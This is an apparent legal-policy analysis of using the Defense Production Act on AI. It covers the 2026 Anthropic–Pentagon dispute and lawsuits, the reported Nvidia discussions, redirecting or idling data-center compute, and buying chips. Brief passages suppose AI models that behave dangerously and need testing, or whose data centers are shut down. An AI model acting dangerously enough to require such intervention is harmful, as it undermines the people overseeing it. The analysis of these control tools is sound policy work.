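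- **Surveillance.** The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could assemble such records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law had "not yet caught up".
- **Autonomous weapons.** He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

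Both arguments appear in the public statement by Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

The Pentagon argued that once the military acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor should not dictate how the technology is used, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Hegseth had said publicly that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

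Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or invoke the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

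Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat that day, citing people familiar with the matter. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in evidence that the government did not dispute, so the account no longer depends on unnamed sources.

### Refusal, and what the government did instead

Anthropic refused on Thursday, and Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on either prohibition. Amodei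 also offered to keep Claude available on his proposed terms while the department moved to another provider.

Trump wrote on his social media site 73 minutes before the deadline that the country would never let a "woke company" dictate how "our great military fights and wins wars", and he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk the same day and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

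The formal steps followed within a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth signed a determination on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The administration never issued a DPA order. Lawfare, a national security law site, reported that by Friday it had "apparently dropped the DPA threat". Its reasons are unclear. Excluding Anthropic was certainly simpler than compelling it, because the government did not have to show that it had the power to compel. Exclusion also fit Hegseth's claim that he had other vendors. But it could not get the Pentagon Claude, which the Pentagon had called exquisite, and the department still required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months,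 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The district court in California heard the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's February 27 announcements and to a designation under one of those laws, Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the challenge to an exclusion under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

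| Date (2026) | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Both | Anthropic files its two cases |
| March 26 | California | Judge Rita Lin grants a preliminary injunction |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The judges refuse to suspend the exclusion |
| August 27 | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | A three-judge panel rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
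| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | D.C. Circuit | The administration opposes a rehearing |

Neither court had to decide whether Title I could have forced Anthropic to comply, but the threat hurt the government's case in California. In March, Lin wrote that the contradiction between the two threats "underscores the complete lack of prior notice or process", according to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*. In August, she cited the threat as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous. She found that they had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, and that this violated the First Amendment. She also noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation and wrote that "we are very close here".

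The D.C. Circuit majority took the Pentagon's fear more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security work. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and that the company's public advocacy played no part.

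The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". As a result, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

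The full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The administration says the case raises no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

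Anthropic argues that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the decision stands, the Pentagon will have another way to pressure a company over contract terms, without the limits of Title I. But that pressure would have little effect in an emergency in which the government needed the company's product, because carrying out the threat would mean giving up the product.

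### Could Title I have forced the change?

The answer depends on whether the government wants an existing service, the same service on different terms, or a modified product.

Title I almost certainly lets the government make a company sell a service it already offers. Rozenshtein describes a priority rating on Claude as a place at the front of the queue for Anthropic's application programming interface, which customers' software uses to send requests to the model. Agencies regularly use ratings to buy software and IT services, and nobody in the dispute questioned that power. A rating would not have helped the Pentagon, which already had Claude and wanted to use it for more purposes.

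Using a rated order to change a supplier's terms is harder. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a rated order on March 2 for a year of Claude at the normal price, with a clause allowing any lawful use, Anthropic could have replied that it never sells Claude to the military without the two prohibitions. It could have added that Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Commerce can override such a refusal, so the Pentagon would probably have needed Commerce's help.

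The government could also have used the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. He could have argued that permission for any lawful use was such a condition. This is the strongest statutory language for the government's case, but it fits the facts poorly. Commerce's rules reserve allocation orders mainly for shortages that priority ratings cannot fix, and Hegseth had just told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The President could have tried to change the rules, since the Act itself is broader.

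Lawyers disagree about which side would have won. The government would have argued that Claude without the prohibitions is the same model with the same weights. Anthropic would have argued that the restrictions are part of the service, and that the Pentagon was asking for a product Anthropic doesn't offer to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government. His view is somewhat more credible because he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

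The government's legal case would have been weakest if it had demanded a modified product. Anthropic would have had to retrain Claude to remove restrictions learned in training, and a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does. Commerce's rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply. The government could have pointed to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and it recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

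James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has written that if Congress meant companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the opposite view. The nearest example from the pandemic is the GM memorandum, which directed the government to make a carmaker accept contracts for ventilators. But GM had already agreed to build them, so no court had to decide whether the government could force a company to make a product it did not ordinarily make.

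The closest court case involved Apple. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make the company write software to unlock iPhones. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps and grants no power to compel production. The DPA does grant that power, so the government would have had a better case against Anthropic than against Apple.

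Retraining would also have raised a free speech question. If decisions about how to train a model are editorial choices, the government would have forced Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

Some lawyers saw no precedent for forcing a change to either the terms or the model. McCarter & English's *Can the Pentagon force an AI company to loosen its guardrails?* quotes a lawyer named Turner, who called the scenario "unprecedented" and expected "a raft of downstream litigation" if the administration acted. Some experts in Grantham-Philips's Associated Press explainer, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, said the same. Neither article distinguished between the two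 kinds of change. The law firm Jones Walker described the allocation power as largely untested since the Korean War. FEMA's 2020 export rule is the main exception, and it only held goods at the border.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon needed a change to the contract or to Claude itself. Lin found that the military's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technologically. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent some tasks. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) describes both kinds of restriction.

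In a DPA case, each side's arguments from the lawsuits might therefore have helped the other. Anthropic argued that it could not control Claude after delivery, which supports the government's claim that only the contract would change. The government worried about guardrails built into the model, which suggests that a new contract would not have been enough and that the government would have had to demand retraining.

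### Threats and court orders

Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with a formal DPA order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and to ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days. The actual lawsuits took longer. Lin granted her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse to suspend the exclusion. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with how the department secures "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". A court reasoning this way would probably leave a DPA order in force during an AI emergency, at least at first.

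The government may not need a court to agree with it if the threat alone is enough. Baker has written that potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Anthropic's case is the clearest test so far, because the company refused publicly and the threat was explicit, and the threat failed within two days. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so the threat does not explain why they agreed, though it may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

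### The reported discussions about Nvidia

Nine months later, The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Act to press the board of Nvidia, the chip designer, to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026. According to the Post's sources, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, discussed the idea over the weekend before the board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23. The fullest summary of the story is Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

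The Post relied on three anonymous sources familiar with the debate. One of them, a Trump administration official, said the government could pressure Nvidia by making it devote a larger part of its output to the military. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* describes another account, in which officials explored requiring such a shift unless the board brought Huang back.

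The Pentagon denied the report through an official who also declined to be named. The official said that the conversations "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and the under secretary had made no such proposal, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. Both the report and the denial rest on unnamed people, and the evidence is much weaker than for the Anthropic threat.

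Even if the discussions took place, they probably had little effect on the board. The Post could not establish whether anyone mentioned the idea to Nvidia, or whether it reached Trump or Vice President JD Vance. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the talks as a threat. Trump and Vance were themselves pressing for Huang's return, and Trump later said he had personally persuaded the board.

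Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the Act at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, doubted that the idea was lawful. He told the Post that the Act offers no basis for tying up the company with government orders, and that export limits would have given the administration more leverage. The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO* also reports his doubts. The Act gives the President no explicit power to appoint a company's executives, and the priority power excludes employment contracts.

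The government can lawfully rate orders for chips the military needs. A rated order meant to force a change of management would be much harder to defend, because the rules forbid rating orders for more than the buyer needs. Most of the damage to Nvidia would have come from the displacement of its commercial customers.

Nvidia might have struggled to prove the motive in court, because section 101 lets the President decide which orders are "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. In her ruling, Lin compared the government's stated reasons with what officials had said and done at the time. Nvidia could have asked a court to do the same for a rated order that followed a threat about Huang's job.

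## Redirecting data centers

Hegseth wanted to change the terms on which the Pentagon used Claude. In an AI emergency, the government might instead need computing time, which cloud providers already rent out by the hour. It might use that time to find flaws in hospital or power-company software before an attacker does, or to test a model that has behaved dangerously. Title I probably covers an order for computing time. It is a weaker tool for taking chips from one AI developer and giving them to another, or for making a developer switch its chips off.

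### Is computing time a service or a facility?

Title I applies to "materials, services, and facilities", and computing time fits at least two of these. The U.S. Code defines services as any effort "needed for or incidental to" certain purposes, including the use of a critical technology item. The President decides which technologies are critical. Since 2009, the purposes have also included "other national defense programs and activities". The definition of facilities covers almost every type of building and services relating to its use, but excludes farms, places of worship and private homes. A data center is a facility, and renting out its capacity is arguably a service relating to its use.

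Whether computing time is a service or a material hardly matters for a single rated order, because the priority power covers contracts and orders in general. It could matter for an allocation order, because the government could call computing time a service to avoid section 101(b)'s scarcity test for materials. An opponent would reply that the Act defines materials to include services "ancillary to the use" of products, and that renting out AI chips might be such a service. In an emergency, the President would probably avoid the argument by making the section 101(b) findings anyway, as Trump did for medical supplies.

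### Who would issue the order, and who must accept it

Executive Order 13603 does not assign computing to a particular department, so computing falls to Commerce along with other industrial resources. Commerce does not have to place the order itself. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists four agencies to which Commerce has delegated the power to rate orders: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the rest of the government.

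A cloud provider would normally have to accept a rated order for computing time, because it already sells that service. But it could refuse a start date that conflicted with earlier rated orders, which any provider that sells computing time to the Pentagon already has.

A company that built a data center only for itself has a better reason to refuse a rated order, because of an exception for things a supplier provides only for its own use. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips and has rented out 3,000 of them in the past two years. It would have to accept rated orders for about 3,000. If it had rented out none, it could refuse all rated orders unless Commerce directed otherwise. Rated orders therefore apply much more easily to a cloud provider's chips than to chips that a developer owns and uses itself.

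If the provider's terms forbid customers to run malicious software, the provider could also object to tests of a model's hacking ability, much as Anthropic could have objected to a rated order that omitted the company's two prohibitions. The government could avoid this dispute by choosing a provider whose terms already allow such tests.

### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose Homeland Security needs 10,000 AI chips for 30 days to search critical software for flaws. That is 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). Rental rates depend on chip type and contract length. At an assumed 2026 rate of $3 per chip-hour, the order would cost $21.6 million. It would cost $14.4 million at $2 and $36 million at $5. The highest figure is less than a tenth of what HHS agreed to pay GM for ventilators.

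Suppose also that the provider has a cluster of 200,000 chips, the number the AI company xAI reported in 2025 for its Colossus data center in Memphis. The order would take 5 percent of the chips. The table uses invented customers to show two ways the provider might find them.

| Use of the chips | Before the order | If scattered chips will do | If the chips must be close together |
|---|---|---|---|
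| Existing rated work | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Spares for breakdowns | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Short-term customers | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Various customers with one-year reservations | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| One AI developer with a one-year reservation | 120,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 |
| Homeland Security | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Searching software for flaws can be split into many separate jobs, so the chips can be anywhere in the building. The provider can take them all from short-term customers, who lose half their capacity, without affecting customers with reservations.

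Training a model on 10,000 chips is different, because the chips must constantly exchange results over a fast network. The provider might have to take a block of chips from the AI developer. The developer would lose a twelfth of its chips for 30 days, equivalent to two and a half days of its full capacity. The actual delay could be longer, since the developer would have to reconfigure its training run for fewer chips.

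A customer who reserved chips a year ahead and paid for them has no more protection against a rated order than one who rented them that morning, because both contracts are unrated. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order on using the Act, states that a rating binds the supplier even if this harms "preexisting, non-rated orders from other customers". Section 707 would protect the provider from a claim for damages. The customer would presumably stop paying for chips it could not use but would bear the cost of the delay, as Horizon did when it lost its Tepezza slots.

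The rules let the provider decide which unrated customers to displace. It would probably protect the customers who bring in the most revenue, even if other customers' work matters more to the public.

### Why installed chips can move faster than a factory

GM had to set up an assembly line before it could make ventilators, but a running data center already has power, cooling and a network. The provider can give the chips to a new user by stopping the existing jobs, erasing the old customer's data and changing who has access. Cloud providers do this every day with customers who pay less in return for accepting interruptions. They could probably free 10,000 chips within hours. The closest comparison from the pandemic is Catalent's vial-filling lines, which switched from one drug to another.

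Computing time also differs from ventilators because it cannot be stored. The government cannot be left with a stock of unwanted chip-hours, and it can return the remaining days if the emergency ends early. But it also cannot stockpile computing time before an emergency. A set-aside could keep 10,000 chips free in advance, but at $3 per chip-hour the provider would lose up to $720,000 a day in rent.

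Several things would make the handover slower than the switch itself:

- **Data and software.** A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second can move that in under three minutes. A 10-petabyte data set would take more than nine days on the same connection. Software written for Nvidia's chips may also need weeks of changes before it runs well on another company's.
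- **Security clearance.** Classified work needs approved buildings and cleared staff, which most commercial data centers lack. Clearing people and approving a site can take months. The government would be much quicker if it could keep the work unclassified or use one of the cloud regions that providers have already built for secret work.
- **Networking.** Ten thousand chips in several data centers can run separate tests, but they are a poor substitute for one cluster when the job is to train a large model.
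- **Other users' critical services.** The same cluster may serve hospitals, banks or a city's emergency call system. The provider may not know what its customers run, so it would have to ask them before choosing whom to displace.

A provider that misjudges which services are critical could be sued, since section 707 probably would not stop a patient from suing over harm caused when a hospital's system went down. The government could reduce that risk by listing in the order the types of work the provider should not interrupt.

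### Running the government's own work

A priority rating suits the government's own defensive or testing work, as in the Homeland Security example, because there is a buyer, a contract and a service the provider normally sells. Baker suggested this use in 2021, writing that the government might prioritize access to cloud computing generally, or "in times of crisis, for government-generated needs".

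The main legal condition is a written determination that the program serves national defense. A program to find flaws in power-grid software should easily qualify, because the Act counts "cyber-based" systems as critical infrastructure.

The rating would secure only computing time. To test a private developer's model, officials would also need access to the model, and the developer could dispute the terms. If the developer refused access, the computing time would be of little use for the test.

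### Moving capacity from one developer to another

Priority ratings can indirectly move some chips between developers. Suppose the Pentagon has a rated contract with a developer for a cyber-defense model. The rating flows down to the cloud provider that rents the developer chips for that contract, so the provider must put that order ahead of unrated ones, including those from rival AI companies. But the developer may not use the rating to get chips for its commercial products, and the rating does not help it get chips that a rival keeps for its own use.

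The government would need an allocation order, probably a directive, to move capacity between developers solely because one should have more and the other less. The Commerce Department would have to explain why priority ratings could not achieve this.

The requirement to spread the burden fairly among suppliers would be harder to meet. Commerce could defend an order that made every large cloud provider set aside 5 percent of its chips, but an order that took 50,000 chips from one company and gave them to its closest competitor looks unfair.

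It is also unclear who would pay. Unlike a rated order, a directive need not come with a buyer and a price. The company that lost its chips would probably sue for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Baker expected such lawsuits, along with claims that the government had gone beyond national defense or ignored its own regulations. He also expected companies to argue that the allocation power had lapsed through disuse. That argument has been weak since FEMA's 2020 export rule, although Baker does not count the rule as an allocation.

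### Idling capacity

The government might want a data center to stop operating, for example because it was running a dangerous model. The wording of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Types of allocation orders* could cover this, because it allows a directive to require a company to "refrain from taking" an action.

The Defense Production Act is a worse fit for orders to shut data centers down than for orders to redirect them. Section 101 lets the President "allocate" facilities, which ordinarily means deciding who gets them or what they are used for, and an order to leave chips idle gives them to no one. The government could answer that stopping a dangerous model protects critical infrastructure and therefore promotes national defense. A court might accept that argument for one cluster and a few days. It would be more skeptical of an indefinite, industry-wide halt to AI training, because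 that would turn a law for mobilizing production into a general power to regulate AI.

The nearest precedent is a 1942 War Production Board order that closed most American gold mines, in the hope that miners and equipment would move to mines producing metals the war effort needed. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the owners compensation. That ruling would help the government argue against compensating the owners of idled AI chips. But the gold mine order was meant to free workers and equipment for other production, whereas idling AI chips would be meant to stop the work itself.

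The government could not get around this by renting the chips and leaving them unused, because its rules forbid rated orders for more than the buyer needs. Cost alone would not prevent it from doing so, since renting all 200,000 chips in the example for 30 days at $3 per chip-hour would cost $432 million, less than the GM contract.

### CSET's call to update the Act

Baker's paper for CSET was an early attempt to work out how the Act would apply to AI. He called the allocation power "broad, if not breathtaking" and thought its breadth might make Presidents hesitate to use it. He would reserve it for an emergency, such as a conflict or a rival country's sudden breakthrough in AI. He wrote that if he were worried about allocating electricity, cloud storage and computing capacity in a crisis, he would want to know beforehand what the limits of the power were and who would oppose its use.

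He listed 12 issues to settle. Four of them bear directly on data centers:

- whether companies must accept new government contracts, including for things they do not ordinarily supply
- how far the allocation power extends
- whether an order under the Act can override other laws, such as health and safety rules
- who is liable when an order causes harm.

He proposed that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel give its view of the allocation power and that Congress add guidance to the Act. He thought the government should talk to companies early about what it might ask for, since many of their objections would be to abstractions.

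The main objection is that rewriting the Act for AI could give the President more power over the industry when he arguably has too much already. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. Baker's proposal could meet this concern, because Congress could also use the update to narrow the allocation power. A narrower but clearer power might be more useful in a crisis, since officials would spend less time arguing about it.

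Changing the law would not solve the practical problems of security clearance, networking and choosing which customers to displace, and a drill would do more to address them. Homeland Security could place a small rated order for computing time in an ordinary month and record how long each step took.

### Vanderbilt's public cloud

In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Dodge (2024) proposes that the government buy AI chips and run its own cloud. It would pay for the chips from the fund that supports Title III and use Title I to get them ahead of other buyers. The cloud would at first mainly serve the government, but could later serve researchers and the public. Dodge notes that President Reagan used the Act in the 1980s to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics.

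A government cluster would have one clear advantage in an emergency, because officials could use it without displacing anyone. But money limits the plan. Dodge put the price of an Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, at up to $30,000. At that price:

| Source of money | Amount | Chips it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Title III action without congressional approval | $50 million | About 1,700 |
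| Congress's appropriation for the fund in fiscal year 2024 | $588 million | 19,600 |
| Cap on the fund, not counting the current year's appropriation | $750 million | 25,000 |

The whole 2024 appropriation would have bought about a tenth of the 200,000-chip cluster, with nothing left for buildings, networks or power. Buying 10,000 chips at $30,000 each costs as much as renting them for almost 14 months at $3 per chip-hour. The government should therefore buy only if it expects to use the chips steadily.

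The President can waive the $50 million limit in a national emergency or by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defense, and Dodge notes that Presidents often waive it. Funding for the Act may also increase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, a 2026 analysis of the administration's plans for the Act, reports that the Pentagon requested $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. The request was nearly 100 times the 2026 appropriation, and $30 billion of the requested money depended on a special budget bill.

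The plan is also open to legal challenge over its purpose. Dodge justifies it by citing national defense and the security weaknesses of private clouds, but his conclusion is mostly about breaking the dominance of a few companies. That may be a good reason to build a public cloud, but it is competition policy, and Grabow's complaint about an elastic definition of national defense applies to it. Dodge also concedes that buying scarce chips could displace important private uses.

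Dodge makes his plan look harder than it is by treating the scarcity test in section 101(b) as a condition for any use of Title I.

### AI 2027 and the pooling of rivals' compute

The most ambitious plan for redirecting data centers appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain, an invented American company racing toward superhuman AI, slows down to make its AI safer while the United States tries to stay ahead of China. The President uses the DPA to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. *AI 2027* presents this as a forecast, not a recommendation.

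The strategic argument for pooling is that it gives the leading developer a larger margin over foreign rivals, which the developer can use for safety work, and leaves fewer companies racing one another. But pooling would also concentrate an extremely powerful technology in one company and remove the competitors who might expose its mistakes.

Title I does not authorize what the scenario describes, except perhaps on a very generous reading. The Act no longer includes a power to requisition property, so the government cannot use it to force a company to sell its data centers. An allocation order could control how a company uses them, but only until a stated end date. Shutting down the five companies' projects would also raise the problem of idling. The government would have a stronger case than for idling alone, though, because the chips would go to another user. Some rivals' chips might be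 of little use to the leader until its engineers had rewritten their software.

Pooling by consent would be easier to defend. Section 708 of the Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement, which gives competitors who cooperate under it a defense against antitrust claims. FEMA set one up in August 2020 for making and distributing medical supplies. Both FEMA and the Attorney General had to make findings first, and the defense covered only activities that FEMA approved. Baker thought a breakthrough in AI might call for something similar, but he called section 708 "so confusing and unclear as to deter its use". A trailing developer would also have to be willing to give up its chips, perhaps in return for payment or access to the leader's models.

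### Electricity and the 2026 energy orders

Data centers need large amounts of power, and in 2026 Trump twice changed who holds the Act's energy powers. Since 2012, the Secretary of Energy had been able to prioritize and allocate energy, including electricity, for national defense. The Secretary of Commerce held a separate power, under section 101(c), over materials, equipment and services needed to "maximize domestic energy supplies".

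On March 13, Executive Order 14391, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), extended the 101(c) power to the Secretary of Energy. Either secretary could then use it without the other. On September 8, a White House order with the same title added the Secretary of the Interior. It also sent energy disputes between secretaries to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. Those involving defense infrastructure or military operations also go to the National Security Council.

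The change mainly helps with building new power supplies. The Energy Department can now rate an order for transformers or circuit breakers without going through Commerce, if the findings required by section 101(c) are in place. The Federation of American Scientists describes both products as scarce, with long lead times. A rating could speed up a power project that serves a data center, but another project would wait longer for its transformer. Section 101(c) does not obviously let the department send electricity to a particular data center, because a data center uses energy rather than supplying it.

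Baker imagined a crisis in which the government had to route energy to "server farms". The department would do this under its older section 101(a) power, but its internal order suggests it would be reluctant. The order describes any allocation as "an extraordinary request" that must involve senior leaders, and it allows extra checks on energy ratings because of the "significant consequences" of intervening in energy markets.

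None of this would matter much to the 10,000-chip order on a normal day, since the chips already have power, but it could matter during a grid emergency. In October 2026, a federal emergency order authorized an electricity distributor to direct "large-load customers" to switch to their back-up power, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). Orders of this kind normally rest on the Federal Power Act, not the DPA. If one department were relying on a data center for urgent work while another wanted it off the grid, they would have to decide which need came first.

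Giving data centers priority for electricity could also hurt the military's other suppliers. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi 2026) examines the PJM Interconnection market, which serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. Companies plan to build 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, equal to about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. The region also has half of the country's aluminum capacity, 55 percent of its titanium capacity and 31 percent of its steel capacity.

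Sofi also argues that physical shortages are only part of the problem. Federal regulators and regional operators govern the wholesale market, states largely control retail rates and local distribution, and no institution can settle who pays if the expected data centers never open. A rating can move a transformer to the front of a manufacturer's queue, but it does not give a data center a state permit. In July 2026, less than three months after Trump declared grid infrastructure essential to national defense, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers.

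## Redirecting AI chips

If the government could not rent enough installed chips, or wanted a cluster of its own, it would have to buy new ones. A rated order could probably get it 10,000 AI chips in working servers within about two months, by taking them from other customers of US companies. The order would add few or no chips to total supply, because most manufacturing is in Asia, where US priority ratings have no legal force.

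### From design to delivery

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but other companies manufacture them. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, produces the processors on silicon discs called wafers. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data quickly. An advanced packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit, and an assembler builds the units into servers.

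The times in the table are rough estimates of the work itself, not counting any wait for a free slot on the production line.

| Stage | Main companies and places | Time for the work | Whom a US rated order binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD, California | None for an existing chip, years for a new one | Both companies |
| Processor wafers | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, with a plant in Arizona | 3–4 months | The Arizona plant |
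| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, a US company that makes it mainly in Asia | 4–6 months, at the same time as the wafers | Only plants in the United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | 1–2 months | Only plants in the United States |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro, in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States | About 1 month | Companies and plants in the United States |

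A server would therefore take about six to nine months if production of its chips had not started. The wait for a production slot can be longer. Micron said in December 2025 that it had already agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. A new buyer in early 2026 would have had to wait for Micron's 2027 output unless an existing customer gave up some of its supply.

The last column follows from a rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training course for companies: "Location is key regardless of ownership." TSMC, a Taiwanese company, must therefore accept rated orders at its Arizona plant, while the American company Micron need not accept them at its plants in Japan and Taiwan.

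A company also cannot pass a rating down its supply chain to a foreign supplier. Nvidia can put a rating on an order to a supplier in Texas but not on one to TSMC in Taiwan. If TSMC needs an American spare part to fill Nvidia's order, it cannot use Nvidia's rating and needs written permission from Commerce to place its own rated order.

In late 2025, Nvidia's wafers from the Arizona plant still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a DPA rating could speed up only the first stage of the chip's manufacturing.

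### Chips that already exist

Nvidia could not refuse a federal agency's rated order just because the agency was a new customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) confirms that a supplier must accept rated orders even from buyers it has never dealt with. An agency would probably order complete servers, though, and the server maker would pass the rating on to Nvidia.

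Suppose that on March 1, Homeland Security orders 1,250 servers with eight chips each from a company in Texas. At $30,000 per chip, the chips alone would cost $300 million. The company might find the 10,000 chips in three places:

| Where the chips are | Number | Who was going to get them | When the server maker has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server maker's own stock | 2,000 | A bank | March 1 |
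| Nvidia's US warehouse | 3,000 | A cloud provider | March 8 |
| Nvidia's next delivery from Taiwan | 5,000 | An AI developer | March 22 |

If assembly takes a month, the last servers would be ready around April 22. If Nvidia receives 50,000 chips a week, the 5,000 from Taiwan are a tenth of one week's delivery. TSMC does not have to change anything, because it ships chips that Nvidia ordered months earlier, and Nvidia decides in California who gets them. A government that needs chips quickly can therefore benefit from foreign production without any foreign company's help, as long as the chips are far enough along in production.

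The server maker can replace the 2,000 chips from its stock by placing a DO order with Nvidia, and that order goes ahead of those from Nvidia's commercial customers. The bank may then get its chips only a little late, while the shortage passes to whichever customer Nvidia puts last.

This route has several limits:

- **Size.** An order for 500,000 chips would take everything Nvidia receives for ten weeks.
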